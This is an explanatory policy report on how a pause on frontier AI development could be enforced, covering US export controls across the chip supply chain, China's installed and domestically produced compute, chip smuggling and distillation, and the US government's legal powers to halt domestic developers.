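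Gan's simulations suggest that the rules for resuming development could matter as much as the length of the pause. If the danger ends when the first country reaches the top level of capability, a two-year mutual pause cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 7%. If the second country carries on until it reaches that level too, the same pause cuts the chance only from 99% to 79%. These percentages come from an invented scenario, but they show why an agreement that covered only the pause, and not how development resumes, could achieve little.

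### Could governments abuse the controls?

A decades-long agreement would give governments lasting power over computing. An authoritarian government could use the monitoring of chips, training code and researchers against its opponents. The two council members could also use it to hold back other countries, and officials could keep the restrictions in place to preserve their own power.

Scher and colleagues accept that governments could misuse such powers but argue that unrestrained development carries a far greater risk of authoritarian rule. If a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world, with little public oversight. They also point out that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear plants and restricts the publication of nuclear research. Narrow legal powers,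 openness and control by several countries could reduce the risk of abuse.

The comparison is persuasive for anyone who expects superintelligence soon and thinks its makers could control it, because monitoring data centres gives a government much less power than owning such a system would. But the agreement's powers would exist from the first day, even if the danger they are meant to prevent never arose. A pause would also leave existing AI in use, including for surveillance and propaganda. The American precedents are only partly reassuring, because China, the other founding member, has no equivalent to the courts and elections that constrain the US government.

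Some features of the draft make it hard for the international body to seize control. For example, the body would not own the chips, and other governments could not access a model without its owner's permission. Capture by the two leading powers is more likely, since they control the council.

The risk would be greatest when development resumed. One of MIRI's conditions for lifting the restrictions is a single global AI project, and Finke warns that such a project, if successful, could become powerful compared with any individual state. Whoever ran it could hold much the same concentrated power that the pause was meant to prevent, so governments would need to decide who would control the project before allowing it to start.

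## Which parts of the chip supply chain can US law reach?

Without a treaty, the main way to enforce a pause would be through the AI chip supply chain, where the United States has more influence than any other country. But no country makes an AI chip alone. *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an estimate that the inputs to a typical chip could cross borders 70 or more times before the product reaches a customer. The US government has direct authority over some of the companies involved, and it reaches many of the others through the American machines and software they use.

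### From design software to data centre

Nvidia's engineers design a chip with specialised software, most of which comes from three companies. They send the design to TSMC in Taiwan, which prints it onto silicon wafers using ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. TSMC also needs machines that lay down, etch and inspect each layer of the chip. Many of these come from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States or from Tokyo Electron in Japan.

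A packaging plant then mounts the processor next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep the processor busy. Other companies build the packaged chips into servers and deliver them to data centres. Chips from AMD and Google go through much the same steps.

The shares in the table are approximate and date from 2024 or 2025.

| Step | Main firms | Concentration | Direct legal authority |
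|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens | About three-quarters of the market between them | United States; Germany for Siemens' parent company |
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Google | Nvidia sells more than all the others together | United States |
| EUV lithography | ASML | The only supplier | Netherlands |
| Fabrication | TSMC | About 70% of contract chip-making, and most AI chips | Taiwan |
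| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | SK Hynix has more than half | South Korea; United States for Micron |
| Packaging | TSMC, ASE, Amkor | TSMC does most of it for AI chips | Mainly Taiwan |
| Servers | Foxconn, Quanta, Dell, Supermicro | Many competing firms | Taiwan, the United States and wherever the plants are |

A step in the chip supply chain with very few suppliers is a chokepoint, because a government that controls those suppliers can hold up every later step. EUV lithography has the fewest suppliers, and it falls under Dutch law. Chip design has more competitors, but the leading designers outside China are American, so the US government can regulate them directly. Server assembly is the hardest step to control because many firms in several countries can do it.

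### How US law reaches a factory in Taiwan

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the legal basis for the US chip rules. It covers exports from the United States, shipments from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the rules and decides who gets a licence. The act allows BIS to issue a final rule without advance notice or public comment, according to the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), so it can tighten or loosen controls quickly.

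CSIS sorts the main controls into four kinds:

- Some apply to listed goods, such as chips above a given performance.
- Others apply to named buyers. The entity list contains companies and institutions, including Huawei, that need a licence to receive US goods.
- A third group applies to uses. In October 2022 BIS began to require licences for otherwise uncontrolled items if a Chinese factory would use them to make advanced chips.
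- The last applies to people. American citizens and companies need a licence to support advanced chip production in China, even if the work involves no American goods at all.

The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to goods made in other countries. A foreign-made item can come under US law if its maker used certain US technology or software, or if a major component of the factory was made with such technology. The item must also be going to a place, company or use that the rule names.

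Huawei's AI chip, the Ascend 910B, shows how this works in practice:

1. A Chinese chip designer, Sophgo, ordered a processor from TSMC. Neither company is American, and the processor did not have to pass through the United States.
2. TSMC uses American equipment, so its processors count as direct products of US technology.
3. Huawei is on the entity list, and since 2020 a version of the rule written for Huawei has covered foreign-made goods. TSMC therefore needs a US licence to supply it, as Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei* explains.
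4. In 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian research firm, took apart a 910B and found a TSMC processor inside. It matched the one that TSMC had made for Sophgo.
5. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo. That November, according to Claims Journal (2025), the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop sending China any chips at seven nanometres or below that could run AI.

The United States clearly had jurisdiction over these processors, but they were shipped anyway. TSMC had dealt with Sophgo, and the link to Huawei was discovered only because an outside laboratory opened up the finished product.

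BIS tightened the procedure in January 2025 with its due diligence rule. Foreign factories and packaging plants must presume that an advanced processor is a controlled AI chip unless they can show otherwise or its designer is on an approved list. This shifts much of the checking from American officials to TSMC and its competitors.

Foreign companies also have financial reasons to obey. Tom's Hardware reported that TSMC could face a fine of more than $1 billion, because the penalty can reach twice the value of the illegal sales. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes two penalties. The German company Bosch paid about $36 million because two of its subsidiaries had supplied Huawei with German-made sensors and software without US licences. Applied Materials paid about $252 million, the legal maximum in its case, after it moved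 some assembly and testing to South Korea and wrongly treated the resulting machines as foreign.

In December 2024 BIS claimed authority over certain foreign chip-making machines bound for China if they contained any US-origin chip. A chip counts as US-origin if it was made with American machines, and CSIS concludes that this covers effectively every chip on earth. A separate version of the foreign direct product rule covers advanced AI chips wherever they are going. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS kept that worldwide scope when it rewrote the rules in November 2026. This scope does not mean that every shipment needs a licence, but BIS could add licence requirements without first finding a new basis for jurisdiction.

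### The rules since October 2022

The first broad controls, in October 2022, restricted sales to China of the best AI chips and the equipment for making them. Nvidia responded with slightly weaker chips that fell just inside the limits. BIS later judged that these were almost as good for training, and restricted them too in October 2023. By then Chinese companies had bought them legally, and DeepSeek trained its R1 model on one type, the H800. In December 2024 BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory.

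In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the AI diffusion rule, the closest any government has come to rationing AI chips worldwide. Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) explains that the rule divided countries into three groups. Close allies faced almost no restrictions, and arms-embargoed countries such as China could not buy the chips. Each country in the large middle group could receive up to 50,000 H100-equivalents from 2025 to 2027, or twice as many if it signed an agreement with Washington. A company could buy up to about 1,700 H100-equivalents a year without a licence, and trusted cloud companies could exceed the country limits. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

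The US government has changed course several times on chip sales to China. In April 2025 it restricted Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with the earlier limits. That summer it reversed the decision in return for 15% of the revenue. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could also sell China the much more powerful H200 if the government received 25%, according to JD Supra.

The resulting rule took effect on 15 January 2026. BIS now decides licence applications case by case, instead of presuming it will refuse them, if several conditions are met. Shipments to China may not exceed half the number of the same chips sold for use in the United States, and may not delay any American order. An independent laboratory must test the chips on US soil, and case-by-case review applies only to exports from the United States, so H200s made in Taiwan must enter the United States before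 they can go to China. Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes a 25% tariff on advanced chips imported for customers abroad, which gives the government a way to collect its share.

Chinese companies could also look for chips outside China. After the government stopped enforcing the diffusion rule, it was unclear whether their foreign subsidiaries needed licences. Quartz (2026) reports that BIS issued guidance in May 2026 saying that they did, and that this had been the law since 2023. But a company can also rent computing power without owning a chip. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, tries to restrict this. (It calls AI "super intelligence" throughout, following an executive order, but means AI in general.)

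Under the new rule, anyone who sends advanced chips to a data centre abroad needs a licence if they know the centre will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. The requirement also applies if a data centre takes on such customers later. Centres that already served them have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. Systems that only recommend products or posts are exempt.

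Morrison Foerster gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 990 × 16, or 15,840, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. Running at 40% of their peak speed, these chips would take 38 days to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, the largest training run that MIRI's draft treaty would allow. BIS adds up the capacity of linked data centres, but a customer might still stay below the threshold by renting from several unconnected ones.

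The November rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will divert them. It removes some of the ways designers in restricted countries could show a factory that their processors were not AI chips. It also repeals the diffusion rule, which had formally remained law for 18 months after the government abandoned it.

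| Measure | Status on 9 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Controls on AI chips and equipment for China (2022, 2023) | In force, with later changes |
| Controls on high-bandwidth memory (December 2024) | In force |
| AI diffusion rule (January 2025) | Never enforced; repealed on 19 November 2026 |
| Due diligence by foreign factories (January 2025) | In force; stricter since November 2026 |
| Extension of the entity list to companies that listed firms own by half or more (September 2025) | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
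| Case-by-case licences for H200s to China (January 2026) | In force |
| Limits on remote access and licences for five more countries (November 2026) | In force |
| AI Overwatch Act, Chip Security Act and Match Act | Not yet law |

The three bills are in the House's final version of the annual defence bill, and Congress is expected to pass them within days, according to *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026). The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips on the level of Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. BIS already presumes that it will refuse licences for these sales, but it can change that policy by itself, and the Act would remove that choice. The Chip Security Act would make companies verify that their AI chips stay in authorised places, which could lead to the kind of location checks that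 a pause treaty would also need. The Match Act targets chip-making equipment. A similar measure, the Gain AI Act, was dropped from the 2025 defence bill after Nvidia, with White House support, lobbied against it.

The November rule controls shipments to data centres abroad, so it does not cover a Chinese company that rents computing power over the internet from chips in the United States. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes another bill, which would clarify that export control law also covers some of this remote use.

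### Rules for keeping a lead

The present rules aim to slow China and keep the United States ahead, not to stop AI development. BIS justified the H200 rule by the need to maintain American "technological superiority", and the rule's conditions protect the supply of chips to American customers. When BIS (2026) announced the November rule, it said the United States was committed to promoting worldwide adoption of its technology. In the five countries where licences are now required, companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting requirements.

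Even the diffusion rule, the strictest of these measures outside China, allowed plenty of chips for frontier AI. A country in the middle group could have used its basic allowance of 50,000 H100-equivalents to repeat the training run for Llama 3.1 405B in about 22 days at 40% utilization. The United States and its closest allies had no cap.

The US government also bargains with the controls. The extension of the entity list took effect in September 2025, and BIS suspended it within two months because of trade talks with China. In November 2026 BIS prolonged the suspension. If a government were using chip controls to enforce a pause, exceptions like these would weaken the pause.

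### Where the United States needs its allies

US law has the most control over AI chips that American companies design. It has less control over the machines another country would need to make its own chips, because many of these machines come from the Netherlands and Japan. Export controls on chips work only while the buyer has no other source, so Dutch and Japanese decisions about exporting these machines largely determine how long the US controls can work.

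Most allies built their export laws around international lists of weapons-related goods. The main list for technology with both civilian and military uses comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that includes Russia. Adding an item requires every member's consent and can take up to three years. The arrangement also rules out measures directed against a particular country. Allies that want to restrict China's access to chip technology therefore have to use national powers.

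| Government | What it can control | Powers and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Lithography machines | EU law lets member states control unlisted goods for public security. The Dutch used this in 2023 to require licences for advanced equipment. Restrictions on named companies require sanctions. |
| Japan | Other chip-making machines and materials | A 1949 trade law, which it used in 2023 for 23 types of equipment. Its list of restricted buyers covers only weapons of mass destruction and some military uses. |
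| South Korea | Most high-bandwidth memory | It can restrict named buyers, but more narrowly than the United States. |
| Taiwan | Fabrication and packaging | It can restrict named buyers and has some controls specific to China. It added Huawei to its own list in June 2025. |

None of the allies has a real equivalent of the US foreign direct product rule. Taiwan, for instance, can stop a shipment from TSMC's plants at home but has no comparable power over goods that others make abroad with Taiwanese technology. CSIS nevertheless concludes that the allies generally have enough legal power to restrict advanced chips and equipment. When they do less than Washington wants, it is often because they lack inspectors or are unwilling to act.

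They have reasons to be unwilling. China is a large market for their companies and has threatened to retaliate. Since 2020 it has passed at least five laws that it can use to exert economic pressure, including export controls that apply abroad. American policy has also been hard to follow. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that Washington's reversals leave the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan unable to plan.

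If the Netherlands or Japan refused to adopt a new restriction, the United States could try to persuade that country, pay for its losses or apply the foreign direct product rule to its companies. So far, the United States has preferred agreement. The December 2024 rule on foreign equipment, for example, exempted machines shipped from the Netherlands and Japan, which had their own controls. But the threat of applying the rule is credible because ASML depends on American parts, including EUV light sources built by a subsidiary in San Diego. In the short run, ASML could hardly keep producing EUV machines if Washington objected.

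If the United States used that power to drastically limit chip exports to everyone, including its allies, Japan and the Netherlands might refuse further bans on selling equipment to China or servicing machines already there, according to the Carnegie Endowment. In the worst case, they might lift their existing restrictions, which would let Chinese chip makers catch up quickly. Countries without access to American chips would also have a strong incentive to help China make more. The United States could respond by applying the foreign direct product rule broadly, but Carnegie warns that this would be diplomatically and strategically risky.

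Taiwan is a different case because it and the United States depend on each other. The United States could cripple TSMC by cutting off its American tools, software and spare parts, but that would also halt production of most of Nvidia's, AMD's and Google's chips. A government that wants to stay ahead in AI would find that threat hard to carry out.

American leverage over foreign manufacturers may also shrink if Washington uses it heavily. Each new claim of jurisdiction gives these companies another reason to replace American parts and software. They could not do this quickly for the most advanced machines, some of which took decades to develop, but a pause meant to last decades would give them time.

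## How much AI development could continue without new US-controlled chips?

An export ban stops new deliveries, but the chips a country already has keep running. A country cut off from new chips soon falls behind, because everyone else is adding them fast. In January 2026 the world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents of AI computing power, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia alone will ship about 23 million more during 2026.

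A country that is far behind in chips may still have enough of them to train a model stronger than any that exists, so keeping it behind is not enough to enforce a pause.

### Who has the computing power

Customs records and production data show that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The American share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, as Yam News' *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成* (2026) reports from the same research. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips, but they are weaker on average.

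Other measures put China's share between about 5% and 15%. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* finds that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the total at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. An Epoch AI count from May 2025 put China's share of the computing power in large clusters at 15%.

The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Emberson calculates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If China added no chips from today while everyone else's stock kept growing at that rate, China would still have all its current chips, but its share of the total would fall from 10% to about 3% in a year and 1% in two.

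China has a lot of AI chips in absolute terms. The figures in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) imply that by the end of 2025 it had legally bought or made about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Smugglers had brought in perhaps another 660,000, for a total of about 1.9 million.

### Training a frontier model on installed chips

A run of 10²⁶ FLOP is larger than those behind most of the Claude models released in 2026, some of which, Kaplan notes, advanced the frontier. The formula for training time gives the number of chips it needs:

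N = C / (T × R × U) = 10²⁶ / (8.64 million seconds × 990 trillion × 0.4) ≈ 29,000

So 29,000 H100-equivalents running at 40% of capacity could finish in 100 days. That is about 1.5% of China's estimated stock at the end of 2025. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | H100-equivalents needed | Share of 1.9 million |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29,000 | 1.5% |
| Chips run at 20% of capacity | 58,000 | 3% |
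| Chips run at 60% of capacity | 19,000 | 1% |
| Run lasts 30 days | 97,000 | 5% |
| Run lasts a year | 8,000 | 0.4% |
| Run takes 10²⁷ FLOP | 292,000 | 15% |
| Run takes 10²⁸ FLOP | 2.9 million | 154% |

Epoch's range for smuggled chips puts China's total between about 1.5 million and 2.8 million. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 1% to 2% of either total, so uncertainty about smuggling matters far less than the size of the run. An export ban comes too late to prevent a run of that size. It could keep China from a run of 10²⁸ FLOP for some time, though better methods would let a smaller run reach the same capability.

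However, before the final training run, developers run many experiments to find out what is worth training at full scale. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025 and used roughly half for research and training. That half is about 29 times the 29,000 in the example. China's whole stock could support about two research programmes of that size, and only if nobody used the chips for anything else.

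China's chips are spread across many companies, and much of the capacity serves customers. A government that considered AI a matter of survival could reassign the chips to one project, but it would then have a mix of Nvidia and Huawei chips, which are hard to use together. Huawei's software is also much less mature than Nvidia's. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips, it could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia.

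China's stock of chips would shrink slowly without replacements. If a fifth of the remaining chips failed each year, about 620,000 H100-equivalents would be left after five years, still enough for 21 simultaneous runs like the one in the example.

### What China can make itself

China also produces its own AI chips, most of them from Huawei. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, performs about half as many operations a second as Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022. Huawei's projected 2026 output is equivalent to about 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's output.

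Other estimates are lower, partly because they count different things.

| Source | What it counts for 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | All Huawei AI chips | 880,000 |
| AI Frontiers | Chips that Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory could supply | 600,000 |
| Institute for Progress | Huawei's advanced AI chips | 155,000–400,000 |
| Epoch AI | Huawei chips with Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory | About 120,000 |

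The Hudson Institute quotes the Institute for Progress figures as 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips, and the table counts each B300 as 2.5 H100s. The 600,000 figure comes from AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory*, which describes its estimates as highly uncertain. Even at the lowest figure in the table, one year's supply of chips would be enough for four training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at once.

Memory is the main bottleneck. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before the United States restricted it in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects them to run out in 2026. Half of Huawei's 2026 chips instead use a slower kind of memory, which is better suited to some of the work of running models than to training them. Only about 240,000 of the 2026 chips have high-bandwidth memory made in China.

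Epoch AI uses a forecast that CXMT, the leading Chinese memory maker, will put 100,000 wafers a month into high-bandwidth memory by the end of 2028, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei could then make almost 1 million H100-equivalents a year. Under optimistic assumptions, it could make 12 to 18 million in 2030. Epoch AI stresses that this would leave Huawei far behind Nvidia, but for a pause lasting decades it matters more that this output would be about as much computing power as the whole world had at the start of 2026.

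**Processors** are a smaller problem for now. Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, makes them on its N+3 process, which fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. The TSMC process Nvidia is moving to fits 224 million. SMIC has to print the finest patterns in several passes with older lithography machines, which is slow and causes more defects.

SMIC does not publish its yield, the share of processors that work, but Huawei's designs suggest that low yield is a problem. Each of Huawei's main chips contains two pieces of silicon, and the company has cut the area of each piece from about 665 to 400 square millimetres. A common approximation for yield is e^(−A×D), where A is the area in square centimetres and D is the number of defects per square centimetre. If D were 0.2, the smaller area would raise the yield from 26% to 45%.

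SMIC would have enough capacity even with a poor yield. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimated that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026. At a yield of 20%, making 1.5 million chips with the smaller pieces of silicon would take about 105,000 wafers, or less than two months' work. SMIC has other customers and products, but the calculation supports Epoch AI's view that memory is what limits Huawei.

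Lithography will matter more later in the decade. Epoch AI doubts that China will produce its own advanced lithography machines before 2030, which would keep SMIC at roughly the five-nanometre level until then. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine, but it had not yet made working chips. Huawei plans to get around this limit by stacking layers of circuits. Its first AI chip of this kind is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia's.

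### Smuggled and rented chips

Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the median, smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing on the way to other buyers and adjusted for undetected cases, which gave a median of 530,000. A separate estimate, based on how much dealers inside China were selling, gave a median of 700,000.

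The agreement between the two sets of evidence is reassuring, though some of the same chips probably appear in both. The biggest unknown is how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI's central guess is that investigators detect a quarter of all smuggling, but its range is 10% to 80%. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk had earlier estimated 452,000, also with a wide range.

Trade statistics also suggest smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, treats the gap as evidence of smuggling but not proof.

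Two cases account for almost 90% of the diversion that Epoch AI lists. In one, US prosecutors have charged employees of the server maker Supermicro over $2.5 billion worth of servers, though the indictment explicitly describes only $510 million worth as reaching China. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, and nobody has shown in court where the rest went. The Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities on its Entity List in November 2026, according to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*.

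On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as the first time Huang acknowledged that smugglers had taken Nvidia's advanced chips to China. The admission is more credible because it was against Nvidia's interest, but it does not establish how many chips were involved. In his written statement (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026), Huang said that he did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips and that no company could stop smuggling alone.

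Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, which was largely legal until the November 2026 rule on remote access. The US government began mapping this trade after the Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026). Estimates of smuggling do not include rented chips.

Rhodium Group calculates that strict enforcement against smuggling and remote access, along with an end to H200 licences, would raise the American advantage over China in computing power from sixfold to twelvefold in 2027. This implies that these three sources would otherwise supply about half of the computing power Chinese companies use.

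Supply was already tightening before the November rule. Downing (2026) reports in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that Nvidia had set its cloud partners abroad a 51% quota for non-Chinese use, and that the black-market price of a rack of B300 chips had reached $2.8 million. A price that high suggests that the controls are working, but also that some buyers can still get the chips.

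### Learning from American models

Chip controls do not prevent distillation, because it takes few chips. In distillation, a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers to many questions. Training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 10 billion tokens of such answers would need about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, which 16 H100s could perform in 11 days. This training run would also use less compute than the level at which MIRI's draft treaty would require a developer to ask permission.

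Reuters reported in November 2026 that China was using American models to train its own, a technique called distillation. One US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap between American and Chinese AI is narrowing, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. American officials have warned that some forms of distillation could violate intellectual property protections, according to International Business Times' *China Turns To American AI To Train Its Own Models* (2026).

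Distillation mainly helps a follower catch up, since the follower needs a stronger model to copy. If the United States paused and China did not, distillation would help Chinese companies reach the American level but would do much less to take them beyond it. American companies could limit distillation by blocking suspicious customers or keeping their best models private, but they could not take back answers that others had already collected.

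### What the controls have done to the gap

The best Chinese models have trailed the best American models by an average of seven months since 2023, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Mahmood, of the America First Policy Institute, cited in testimony to Congress. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, put the lag at six to nine months in November 2026 and estimated that the United States had about seven times as much computing power as China.

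Leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly called a shortage of chips their main constraint, according to the Hudson Institute. They may have reasons to exaggerate, such as winning state support, but DeepSeek's failed attempt to train on Huawei chips and the black-market prices suggest that the shortage is real.

It is harder to say how much of the lag the controls caused, because nobody can observe what China would have built without them and Chinese companies also have less money. Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*.

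Chinese companies also lag by less than one would expect from the difference in chips. With algorithmic progress of three- to sixfold a year, a developer with a seventh of the compute would need 13 to 21 months to catch up. Chinese companies appear to do so in about half that time. Distillation and published research probably help, and companies can concentrate their chips on a few important models.

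Some evidence suggests that the gap has narrowed. *China has subverted the AI race* (Cain, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 ranked third on a leading capability index at its launch, behind two American systems. The website *US vs China*, citing Stanford University's AI Index, reports that the best American and Chinese models scored 2.7 percentage points apart, down from at least 17.5 in early 2023. But scores also converge when tests become too easy for both countries' models. And if Moonshot relied on rented Nvidia chips, Kimi K3 is weak evidence that China can do without American hardware.

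The controls have also helped Huawei. *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the company expects its AI chip revenue to grow from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026 as Chinese companies look for alternatives to Nvidia. Each company that switches also finds faults in Huawei's software that Huawei's engineers can fix. *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* (Hale, 2026) describes a report that concluded the controls had helped China's wider tech supply chain too.

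However, China was trying to replace foreign chips long before the US export controls of October 2022, and it has discouraged purchases even when the US allowed them. After the US let Nvidia sell the H20 again in 2025, China restricted imports of it. The controls probably sped up a policy that China would have followed anyway. So far, China's substitutes are too few and too weak to make up for the chips it has lost.

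That could change by 2030. Rhodium Group compares how many times more computing power the United States would then have than Chinese companies:

| US policy | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Looser controls, with regulated renting | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict controls with fast growth in Chinese production would leave the same gap as loose controls with slow growth. Huang and other opponents of tighter controls argue that such controls would speed up Chinese production. If they are right, the United States could gain a large lead for a few years under strict enforcement and then lose much of it.

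## Could the United States impose a pause alone?

The argument that the United States could impose a pause without a treaty has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Developers need large numbers of advanced chips to build frontier AI.
2. The United States can cut off the supply of those chips.
3. Rivals cannot replace them soon.
4. The US government could therefore hold back AI development everywhere by its own decision.

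The first premise is true of today's leading models but weakens as methods improve. Chatham House argues that developers increasingly gain from better algorithms and model design, and cites DeepSeek, which released a strong model at far lower cost than its American competitors. But DeepSeek trained its R1 model on Nvidia chips, and Chatham House accepts that the controls limit Chinese computing power.

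The second premise holds only for new deliveries. Washington cannot switch off chips that are already in China, and a small share of them could train a frontier model within months. Smuggling adds to that stock. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. About 1.5 million H100s would draw that much, at roughly a kilowatt each. Chinese companies can also legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

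The third premise will probably hold for a few years, because Chinese factories make far too few AI chips to replace Nvidia's. That could change by about 2030.

Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would not follow, because the most advanced developers are American and an export ban would not stop them. It might even speed them up, since Nvidia would have more chips to sell at home. The argument also needs the premise that the US government would halt American developers.

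Some strategists imagine getting around this by having a US government project build superintelligence first and then use it to control AI development elsewhere. But that would mean building the technology a pause is supposed to prevent.

### Could Washington stop American companies?

The US government has already forced an American company to withdraw its best models. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those inside the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff, according to Chen's *Anthropic is complying with a government order* (2026). Anthropic disputed the government's reasons but complied. It disabled both models for all customers, as DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*.

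The Commerce Department lifted the export restrictions on Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June after a national security review, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). The government then restricted access to OpenAI's models too, according to Parekh's *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (2026).

Export law can apply inside the United States because it treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export to that person's country. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (Egan, 2026) discusses the directive as an unprecedented use of these controls. The directive took effect within a day or so and restricted who could use two finished models. But a company whose American staff trained a new model for American customers would not obviously be exporting anything.

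The government has other powers, and each has a gap.

| Legal basis | What it could do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Export Control Reform Act (2018) | Keep models, chips and technical knowledge from foreigners, including foreign staff | Does not clearly cover work by Americans at home |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (1977) | Block transactions in which a foreign country or person has an interest | The threat must come largely from abroad |
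| Defense Production Act (1950) | Make companies report on their work, or direct scarce goods such as chips to defence needs | Congress wrote it to promote production, not to stop it |
| A new law | Prohibit training above a threshold and create an agency to enforce it | Congress must pass it, and the president must sign it unless two-thirds of each house override a veto |

President Biden used the Defense Production Act in 2023 to make companies report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Going from a duty to report to a general halt would be a big step, and companies would have several grounds on which to sue:

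- The president may lack the authority. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills without permission from Congress. In 2026 it ruled that the emergency powers act does not authorise tariffs. Judges who expect Congress to speak clearly on major economic questions would probably doubt that an old statute allows a halt to AI development.
- Research may count as speech. A federal appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code. A ban on publishing new methods would therefore be easier to challenge than a limit on what data centres may run.
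- The government may owe compensation for making expensive property useless. The Supreme Court held in 2002 that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe did not automatically require payment. A pause with no end date would be harder to defend.

A president could probably use existing powers to delay American developers for weeks or months, especially if the companies chose to comply, as Anthropic did. A pause lasting years would need a new law. One precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which gave the government a monopoly on the material for nuclear weapons.

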